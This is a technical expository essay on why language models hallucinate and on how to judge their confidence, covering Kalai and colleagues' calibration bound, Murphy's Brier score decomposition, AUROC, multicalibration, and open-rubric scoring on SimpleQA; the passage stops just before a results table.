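The miscalibration term is $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of texts that the classifier labels valid, and $\hat p(A)$ and $p(A)$ are the total probabilities of these texts under the model and under the source.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies a certain amount of invalid output.

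- It may label an invalid text as valid. Each invalid text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model produces this one with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.
- It may label valid texts as invalid. Let $B$ be all the texts with model probability at or below $1/|E|$. These mistakes make up $p(B)/2$ of the test. The model gives $B$ a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|V|$ texts in $B$ are valid, and each has probability at most $1/|E|$, so they account for no more than $|V|/|E|$ of that total. The rest is invalid output.

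Adding the two parts gives the bound. The argument does not depend on how the model works internally or on whether it writes one token at a time.

The same inequality holds for models that respond to prompts if $|V|$ is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt and $|E|$ is the smallest number of invalid ones.

### One birthday in five

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and a model can't infer the right one from other people's birthdays. Suppose the training data consists of birthday questions with correct answers, and 20% of the examples are about someone who appears only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of future questions will be about people who aren't in the data.

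Suppose a model has memorised every birthday it saw and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates for everyone else. Each of those dates gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all invalid. That is correct for the 364 wrong dates but wrong for the right one. Right dates of unseen people make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test, so $\text{err}_{\text{class}} = 0.1$. There are two valid replies to each question, the right date and "I don't know". With $\delta = 0$, the bound is

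$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times 0.1 - \frac{2}{364} - 0 \approx 0.194$$

The model's actual error rate is $0.2 \times 364/365$, or about 0.199.

A more sophisticated model can't get around this by preferring some dates to others. The training data has no information about the unseen birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues treat them as if they were chosen after training ends. Any way of labelling dates for these people as right or wrong then has an expected error rate of one half on an equal mix of the two.

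The rule that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear once is an approximation for large datasets. The full theorem subtracts a further $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples. With 100 million examples this is about 0.015, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. With one million it is about 0.12, and the guaranteed rate is about 8%. This is still a big improvement on the 2024 bound for facts with only a few hundred wrong alternatives. For birthdays, the third term alone in the 2024 bound would be at least 300/364, or 0.82, which makes that bound almost uninformative.

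### Why pretraining keeps the miscalibration term small

These bounds would have no force if ordinary models had a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small, with a simple version of the argument that a proper score rewards calibration. Multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by some number $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average logarithmic loss changes by

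$$-\,p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - \hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

At $s = 1$ the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, which equals $\delta$ up to sign. If the model assigns the texts in $A$ a total probability of 0.9 and the source assigns them 0.8, slightly lowering the model's probability for these texts reduces the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end training with a small $\delta$.

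A small $\delta$ is also a weak requirement, because $\delta$ compares only two totals for a single group of texts. A model that gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero without having learned anything. The theorem therefore doesn't require the model to be calibrated in every respect.

### A model that declines to guess

Four hypothetical models know the same 80% of birthdays and answer questions about them correctly with confidence 1. They differ only in how they handle the other 20%. Each gives its confidence as a number separate from the text that the theorem covers.

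| Reply about an unknown birthday | Confidence | False replies overall | δ | Confidence calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date drawn evenly at random | 1/365 | 19.9% | 0 | Yes |
| A date drawn evenly at random | 1 | 19.9% | 0 | No |
| "I don't know" | None | 0% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Always the same arbitrary date for that person | 1 | 19.9% | 0.2 | No |

The model that says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and every answer it gives with confidence 1 is correct. Its text is badly miscalibrated, because the source always gives a date and the model often doesn't. So calibrated confidence doesn't require calibrated text, and the theorem is no objection to calibrated confidence as a goal. (The example assumes that the model can tell which birthdays it knows, which is a separate problem.)

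Kalai and colleagues conclude that "language models which do not err must not be calibrated". This is correct if "calibrated" means a small $\delta$, but misleading if read as a statement about confidence. The theorem is still a reason not to make calibration of generated text the goal for a finished assistant. It also shows that removing every error from the training data would not stop a pretrained model from making things up.

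The last row of the table shows a model whose text is as miscalibrated as the abstaining model's but which states as many falsehoods as the first two models. Miscalibration removes the guarantee that a model will err, but the model errs less only if probability moves from falsehoods to true statements or to "I don't know".

Both papers reprint two plots from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence. The model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala present this as the pattern their theory suggests, in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, though they note that their own notion of calibration is different. The difference matters here because the probability the model gives an option on such an exam is also its confidence in that option. The plots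 therefore show that the model's confidence became less well calibrated, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

In fact, Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option, and it has no miscalibration term. If there are $C$ options and exactly one is right, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier built from that family of models can reach. On such an exam, giving up calibration does nothing to lower the minimum error rate. The theorem is really about models that are too simple for a task. A trigram model sees only the previous two words, so it can't know whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the sentence began with "She" or "He". If both beginnings are equally common, $C = 2$ and $\text{opt} = 1/2$,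 and the model is wrong at least half the time.

### Objections to the theorem and its uses

Some writers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, and Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli called it an innate limitation of large language models in the title of a 2024 paper. Kalai and colleagues reject this claim for anything other than a pretrained model. A system that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. In its summary of their paper, OpenAI writes more generally that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. This reply is correct, but the question-and-answer system would be useless for most of what people ask, and the reply doesn't show how many correct answers a model has to give up to avoid errors.

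Another common explanation is that models hallucinate because they write one word at a time and can start sentences they can't finish correctly. For example, after writing "Adam Kalai was born on", a model has to produce some date. Kalai and colleagues answer that any probability distribution over whole texts can also be written as a sequence of next-word probabilities, so their bound would apply equally to a model that produced entire documents at once. They don't deny that a particular architecture can cause additional errors.

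The assumptions are easier to challenge. Real facts overlap, so a model could state some facts without having read them. For example, if it has read that Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, it could state that she has eaten there at least once. Real documents also contain many facts, and Kalai and Vempala concede that this might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bound wouldn't apply. The 2025 paper argues more confidently that real conditions are worse than the idealised setting, because real training data contains errors that models can copy. Both effects are plausible, but neither paper measures them combined. The share of facts seen once is therefore safer to use as a rough guide to which topics are risky than as a forecast of a particular model's error rate.

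The calibration of a model's text is also hard to measure. Checking it requires adding up the model's probabilities for every possible wording of each fact, which Kalai and Vempala acknowledge may be infeasible. The source's true probabilities are usually unknown as well. This is why the main experimental tests use small artificial datasets.

### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first such tests in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. They varied how often facts repeated and trained each model on 10,000 samples. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose,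 so the false share could stay far below the share of facts seen once without breaking the bound.

They then changed miscalibration by counting some training examples twice, which left the share of facts seen only once unchanged. When they counted 312 examples twice, about 6% of the data, hallucination fell by half in some cases. Doubling every example had no effect, as expected, because it left the relative frequencies the same.

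The second set of experiments used four small language models fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy at completing a given fact stayed about where it had been before the repetition began, but it would have continued to improve without the repetition.

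T5-Large also hallucinated less when the repetition came late, but two versions of GPT-2 hallucinated more. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10%. Combining early and late repetition had little or no effect on any of the four models. Miao and Kearns suspect the results differ because T5 and GPT-2 read text differently, but they don't test this. Current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to how well the method would work for them.

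None of this contradicts the theorem, which only sets a minimum rate of falsehoods. Making a model's text less calibrated lowers that minimum, but the actual rate can still go up, as it did for GPT-2. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide and don't check it strictly, because the exact relationship varied a lot between models. The published version of their paper lists two reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala's. They were well placed to check the theory, but a replication by people less connected to it would be useful.

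The paper also uses two meanings of calibration that are easy to confuse. When it introduces the topic, it calls a model calibrated if, among the statements the model rates near some probability, that proportion are factual. This is calibration of confidence, but all the experiments measure calibration of generated text. They therefore don't show whether repeating examples made the models' confidence better or worse calibrated.

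Miao and Kearns also derive a version of the bound that is usable outside the laboratory, because one can estimate its miscalibration term from the training sample. This version adds an error term that depends on the number of groups. With 200 groups and 100,000 examples, the added term is about 0.027, small enough for the bound to remain informative when many facts appear only once.

### Valid output and broad output

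Repeating a few training examples makes a model more likely to state those facts and less likely to state anything else. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may become predisposed to bring them up, and compare this to a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. A model can always avoid falsehoods by saying less, and a separate line of theory studies this trade-off without reference to calibration.

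In this theory, a "language" is a set of valid strings. A generator sees more and more examples from an unknown language, which it knows to be one of a given collection, and has to produce valid strings that it hasn't seen. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether it can do this while also covering the full range of the language. The opposite of this breadth is mode collapse, a term from research on image generators that kept producing the same few kinds of picture. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for many collections of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to cover all the valid output.

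The calibration condition in Kalai and Vempala's theorem requires a model to give unseen facts their full share of the probability. A model that only repeats its training data fails this condition, and so does one that says "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't read about.

Intermediate positions are also possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines how much of a language a generator can cover if a fixed rate of its output may be invalid. For every combination of error rate and coverage, there is a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. For one such collection, a generator can cover at most half of the valid strings if up to 10% of its output may be invalid. These collections are mathematical constructions, and nobody knows where English text about the real world would fall. The paper leaves open when a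 higher error rate lets a generator gain breadth, and most work in this area doesn't account for limits on computing power.

Breadth matters most when people want something new from a model, such as a list of hypotheses to test. It matters much less for a stranger's birthday, because a random guess is right only once in 365 times, so a model that declines to guess withholds almost nothing true. But many uncertain answers are much more likely to be right than that. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a hundred answers and gives none of them, it avoids about 40 errors and withholds about 60 correct answers.

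## The view that calibration must be joined with informative confidence

Two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first has confidence 0.6 in every answer. The second has confidence 0.9 in 60 answers, of which 54 are correct, and 0.15 in the other 40, of which 6 are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a user gains 1 from each correct answer they use, loses 3 from each wrong one, and can ignore any answer. The user would do best to ignore all of the first model's answers and earn nothing, but would earn $54 - 18 = 36$ by using only the second model's high-confidence answers.

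People who consider calibration necessary but not sufficient want confidence figures that match accuracy and also vary from answer to answer as much as the model's knowledge allows.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the Brier score separates these two qualities. Put all answers with the same confidence into one group. Group $k$ has confidence $c_k$, accuracy $o_k$ and a share $w_k$ of all the answers, and $\bar o$ is the accuracy over all of them. A correct answer scores $(1-c_k)^2$ and a wrong one $c_k^2$, so the group's average is

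$$o_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-o_k)\,c_k^2 = (c_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the group is calibrated. The second, averaged over the groups, is the refinement score that Foster and Hart use. It can be split again. Since the products $w_k o_k$ add up to $\bar o$, the average of $o_k(1-o_k)$ equals $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ minus the variance of the group accuracies. The whole score is therefore

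$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is high when some groups are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Here are four models that are right 60% of the time, for which it is 0.24:

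| Confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for 60% of answers, 0.15 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 for the same two groups | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| 1 for every answer | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.4 |

The resolution in the second row is $0.6 \times 0.3^2 + 0.4 \times 0.45^2 = 0.135$. The model in the third row sorts its answers just as well but understates the difference between the groups. It has a much worse ECE than the constant model but half the Brier score.

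A developer can recalibrate the third model by replacing 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.15. Relabelling can't make the constant model informative, because it gives the same confidence to answers in both groups. Relabelling can remove information, however. Replacing both 0.9 and 0.15 with 0.6 keeps a model calibrated but reduces its resolution to zero.

Resolution is therefore scarcer than calibration, and a comparison of two models should give it more weight. But a user who sees only the uncorrected confidence scores still needs calibration, because the third model's 0.8 could lead her to ignore answers worth using.

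### Sharpness subject to calibration

Forecasters of wind speed or temperature face the same problem, though they give a whole probability distribution instead of one number. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed judging such forecasts by the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

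They motivate the rule with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each day, the state of the atmosphere is a number $\mu$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both can state a range that contains the outcome 90% of the time, but the ideal forecaster's range is about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is about 4.7.

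The standard check for calibration in this setting records the probability each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ideal and climatological forecasters passed, and so did two forecasters with deliberate errors. In one of these, which Gneiting and colleagues take from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, one of three students is chosen at random to make each forecast. One is biased upwards, one is biased downwards, and one gives ranges that are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel, and the combined record departs from perfect calibration by at most 0.0032.

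For an answer that is either right or wrong, a confidence figure is sharp when it is close to 0 or 1. Sharpness has no value by itself. The model that gives a confidence of 1 for every answer is as sharp as possible, but it has the worst Brier score in the table. This is why the rule makes calibration a condition.

A proper scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. When a model is calibrated, $o_k = c_k$ in every group, and its Brier score is the average of $c(1-c)$, which falls as confidence moves towards 0 or 1. Among calibrated models with the same accuracy, the sharpest therefore has the best (lowest) score. The logarithmic score ranks the two calibrated models in the table the same way, with 0.67 for the constant model and 0.36 for the other.

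The scores and the rule can still lead to different choices when a model is not calibrated. The Brier score ranks the model that states 0.8 and 0.3 above the constant model, while a strict reading of the rule would disqualify the first for its miscalibration. The Brier score seems the better guide here, because recalibration can correct that miscalibration. Gneiting and colleagues also recommend proper scoring rules for ranking forecasters, alongside separate checks of calibration and sharpness.

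### Calibration and closeness to the truth

Philosophers have debated the same issue by asking whether a person's confidence is good when it matches frequencies or when it is high for truths and low for falsehoods. The philosopher James Joyce takes the second position in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). His Dominance axiom requires that a person's score on any measure of accuracy improve when she becomes more confident in a truth or less confident in a falsehood and her other beliefs stay the same.

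Calibration can worsen even when one belief moves towards the truth and none moves away. Suppose someone has confidence 0.5 in each of two statements, one true and one false. She is perfectly calibrated. If she then raises only her confidence in the true statement, to 0.8, her expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.35, while her Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.145. Going back to 0.5 would restore her calibration but make her less confident in a true statement.

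*Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (Seidenfeld, 1985) raises the related objection that a calibration score over a short record gives forecasters an incentive to hedge. Suppose a forecaster believes that two independent events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If she reports those numbers, each forecast is alone in its group, and the expected gap between forecast and outcome is 0.32 for both. If she reports 0.5 twice, the forecasts share a group. There is a 68% chance that exactly one event happens, which makes her perfectly calibrated, and otherwise the gap is 0.5. Her expected ECE is therefore 0.16, half of what it would be if she reported her beliefs. But her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, so a proper scoring rule removes the incentive.

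The philosopher van Fraassen (1983) also defends calibration, in *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability*. He holds that a single outcome cannot make a forecast correct or incorrect. A meteorologist who announces an 80% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Only a long record can vindicate her, and calibration is for such a record what truth is for a scientific theory. Scientists also want theories to be informative, but a more informative theory is more likely to be false. Van Fraassen finds both aims, calibration and informativeness, in the Brier score. He could therefore say that the person who moved from 0.5 to 0.8 became more informative but less reliable, and that calibration was meant to measure only reliability.

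He also had a more modest purpose than ranking forecasters, which was to explain why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. He argued that beliefs are unreasonable if they could not possibly turn out calibrated. One step in his argument is a lemma that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if she sorts days into classes and states the frequency of rain in each class correctly for the days in question. But the lemma holds for any way of sorting the days, including putting them all in one class, so it gives her no reason to look for the finer classes that people who want informative confidence ask for.

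Abner Shimony defended calibration by arguing that degrees of belief are meant to match objective probabilities. This is a strong reply when such probabilities exist. Someone who raises her confidence in heads from 0.5 to 0.8 before a fair toss has made a mistake, even if the coin lands heads. Joyce can answer that she became more accurate by luck, since he treats accuracy and justification as separate virtues of a belief. Shimony's reply has less force for most questions people ask a chatbot. A stranger's birthday, for example, is already settled, so any probability between 0 and 1 is relative to what the model knows, and a model that knows more should have different confidence.

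Robert Williams and Richard Pettigrew give calibration a smaller role in *Accuracy and Calibration*, an article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. They consider someone who has the same confidence in every statement in a set, and require a measure of accuracy to rate her highest when that confidence equals the share of the statements that are true. The Brier score passes this test. If $c$ is her confidence and $o$ is the share of true statements, her average score is $(c-o)^2 + o(1-o)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $c = o$. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome fails because it rewards confidence more extreme than the share of true statements. They argue that any continuous measure that adds up over statements and passes the test is a strictly proper scoring rule. Calibration then helps to select a measure of accuracy that rewards more than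 calibration.

### Discrimination and AUROC

Machine learning researchers usually use the term "discrimination" for the missing quality, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows the shares of correct and wrong answers that lie above each possible confidence threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

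The constant model has an AUROC of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. The model that states 0.9 and 0.15 gives a confidence of 0.9 to 90% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones. If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, the correct one has the higher confidence with probability $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$, and the two tie with probability $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.22$. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is $0.765 + 0.11 = 0.875$.

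AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A model that gave 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.50 to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but nobody could act on its scores without first learning that the cutoff lies between those two values. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, while ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a report that gives only one of them can make a poor model look good.

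Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. One group of researchers reported an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, measuring confidence by how much repeated answers varied in meaning. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which involve more obscure facts. Because these two models date from 2023 and 2024, these figures are weak evidence about current models and don't settle whether training can raise AUROC.

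### The cost of weak discrimination

To estimate the drawbacks of this level of discrimination, Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and declines to answer when its confidence is too low. They generated 25,000 artificial answers and drew a raw confidence score for each from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For correct answers they used Beta(1.8, 1.0), which makes high scores more likely, and for wrong answers Beta(1.0, 1.3), which makes low scores slightly more likely. They chose these shapes to imitate the confidence profiles in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

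They then recalibrated the confidence scores with isotonic regression, which replaces raw confidence with observed accuracy without reversing the order of any two answers. The smooth calibration error fell to only about 0.014. Any remaining penalty therefore had to come from the overlap between the two distributions (AUROC 0.71), not from miscalibration.

Raising the threshold for answering reduced errors but also reduced correct answers. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95. Yona and colleagues found no value that high for questions that depend on knowledge.

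The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. On 100 questions, the simulated model gives about 36 correct answers and 5 wrong ones and declines the other 59, so about one in eight of the answers users see is wrong. If the target were instead one error in every 20 answers given, then under the same two distributions the model would have to discard about 97% of its correct answers, compared with the reported 52%.

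However, AUROC alone doesn't determine how many correct answers a model must discard to reduce its errors. Two extreme signals, both with an AUROC of 0.71, illustrate this for a model that is wrong on 25% of questions. One identifies 42% of the correct answers with certainty but can't distinguish the rest from errors. With this signal, the model can cut its errors to 5% of questions by discarding 46% of its correct answers, and eliminate errors by discarding 58%. The other signal identifies 42% of the wrong answers with certainty but can't distinguish the rest from correct answers. The model must then discard 66% of its correct answers to reach 5%, and all of them to eliminate errors. The simulation's result therefore depends on what the beta curves assume about how many wrong answers have very high confidence. Yona and colleagues advise researchers to plot the full curve of correct answers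 against errors instead of reporting only AUROC.

They also plot results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the leading models in the plot answered nearly every question and made many errors. Those that declined more often also gave fewer correct answers, and no model combined many correct answers with few errors. This fits their argument, but the plot doesn't show how well the models' confidence could have separated correct answers from errors, because a model trained to always answer may have that ability and never use it.

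The simulation also allows the model only to answer or decline. A model that attached its calibrated confidence to every answer would not discard any answers, and users could set their own thresholds. Yona and colleagues similarly argue for faithful uncertainty, in which the model still gives its doubtful answers but phrases them to show its doubt.

### Errors that cancel across subgroups

A chatbot can be calibrated overall but not on subsets of its record, like the forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain. Suppose it answers 100 geography questions and 100 medical ones, all with confidence 0.7, and gets 90 of the geography questions and 50 of the medical ones right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence is 0.2 too low on geography and 0.2 too high on medicine.

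Someone who loses 2 from an error has a confidence threshold of two thirds, so she will use all these answers. On the geography questions she earns $90 - 20 = 70$. A nurse with the same payoffs who asks only the medical questions gets $50 - 100 = -50$. Calibration guarantees that confidence is safe to act on across the whole mixture of questions, but hardly any users ask that mixture.

Van Fraassen gives an example in which the cancelling errors are also illogical. On each of 100 days, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 for rain, 0.5 for rain or snow, and 0.3 for rain, snow or hail. The actual frequencies are 0, 0.5 and 0.6. Of the 200 forecasts at 0.3, 60 come true, so she is perfectly calibrated. But she considers "rain, snow or hail" less likely than "rain or snow", which it cannot be. Scoring each kind of forecast separately exposes the error.

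Correcting the chatbot's confidence to 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for medicine calibrates it on both topics. It also adds 0.04 of resolution, which lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. A model calibrated on each subgroup has to be more informative wherever the subgroups differ in accuracy, so asking for discrimination is partly asking for calibration on more groups.

### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) turned this demand into a formal standard, multicalibration, out of concern for fairness. In one of their examples, a lender predicts who will repay a mortgage and gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability, the community's average. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they exclude the members who would repay.

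Let $x_i$ be the predicted probability for case $i$, let $p^*_i$ be the true one, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of groups, which may overlap. The predictions are $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every predicted value $v$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*_i \mid i \in S,\ x_i = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

The full definition leaves out a small fraction of each group because some values occur too rarely to check. For a chatbot, a case would be a question with the model's answer, and the groups might be topics, languages, or questions that ask for a date.

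Requiring confidence to match accuracy in every possible group would be too much, because one such group contains exactly the wrong answers, and confidence there would have to be zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. A forecaster predicts rain with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, and it rains on 8 days out of 10 in the first and 2 out of 10 in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her two sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The groups in $\mathcal{C}$ are therefore limited to those that a simple computation, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, can identify from the data beforehand.

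The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts with any set of predictions and looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than $\alpha$. It shifts those predictions to match the average outcome and searches again. If the shifted predictions make up a share $m$ of all cases and were off by $\Delta$, the shift lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by $m\Delta^2$. This distance can't fall below zero, so the process ends after a limited number of corrections. Because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, multicalibration requires little loss of accuracy. They prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists whose squared error exceeds that of the best predictor in any chosen class by less than $6\alpha$.

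The main cost is data. If every group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of all cases, the number of graded examples their method needs grows as

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

A million groups require only twice as many examples as a thousand. But halving $\alpha$ multiplies the requirement by about 45, and protecting groups that make up 0.1% of questions takes 1,000 times as many examples as protecting groups that make up 10%. Computing time is also an obstacle when there are many groups, because the method may have to search through all of them for each correction. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a running time that grows as some power of the number of groups.

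More recent work shows that much of the data requirement is unavoidable. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of examples that any learner needs, even one that randomises. The bound holds even when the number of groups grows only as the fourth power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis to more complex predictions with $k$ levels and finds that learners need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the simplest case, $k = 1$, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. These results describe worst cases, and real questions may be easier.

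Multicalibration also can't create information that the data lacks. If a lender knows only which community each applicant belongs to, predicting the community's average for every member is enough to meet the standard, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot's developer has much more information, including the wording of each question and the model's internal states. But many of a chatbot's errors are about obscure people and events. Each of those topics makes up a tiny share of users' questions, so checking the model's confidence on each would take an enormous number of graded answers.

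## The view that the cost of errors should set the target

Most users need useful answers. They don't need a model's confidence to be checked on every topic, which is expensive. On this view, a developer decides how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, then judges the model by the total value of its decisions to answer or withhold an answer. Calibration matters only as far as it raises that total.

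The idea goes back at least to 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out how a classifier should trade errors against the cost of declining to classify. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) names this "reject option" as the classical basis for work on abstention.

Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to argue that calibration error is no substitute for counting errors. A model that attaches 0% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they are all right. A reader who ignores confidence figures would much prefer the model that is always right.

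### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being correct, guessing scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any beliefs a test-taker might have, because some answer must be right and so at least one has a positive chance. A model that guesses 36,500 unknown birthdays, each with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, can expect to score 100 points more than if it had said "I don't know" each time, and to make about 36,400 false statements.

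Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, since its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so a method that replaces wrong guesses with "I don't know" can appear to make a model worse.

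### Open rubrics

The proposed remedy is the open rubric, a question that comes with its own scoring rule. The rule gives

$$s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a correct answer} \\ t & \text{for abstaining} \\ 0 & \text{for an error} \end{cases}$$

An answer with probability $p$ of being correct scores $p$ on average, and abstaining scores $t$, so answering is better exactly when $p > t$. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. A reward of $t$ for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$ for errors, where $t$ is the correctness threshold from the case for calibration. Thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

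Exams have long penalised errors, but telling the model the penalty is new. It lets the model take more risks when the penalty is small. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Its accuracy was lower without the instruction because it declined so many questions, rather than because it had less knowledge.

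Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model that says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below the stated threshold. An examiner can test this without asking the model for a confidence figure. If a model answers a question at a threshold of 0.5 but declines it at 0.75, its behaviour is consistent with a confidence between the two.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would favour a method that reduces errors. The method was a simple consistency check in which a model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

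They ran it in February 2026 on four leading models of the time and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with the question alone and then with a rubric at each of the four thresholds. In the table, each error subtracts the penalty and each abstention scores 0. Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

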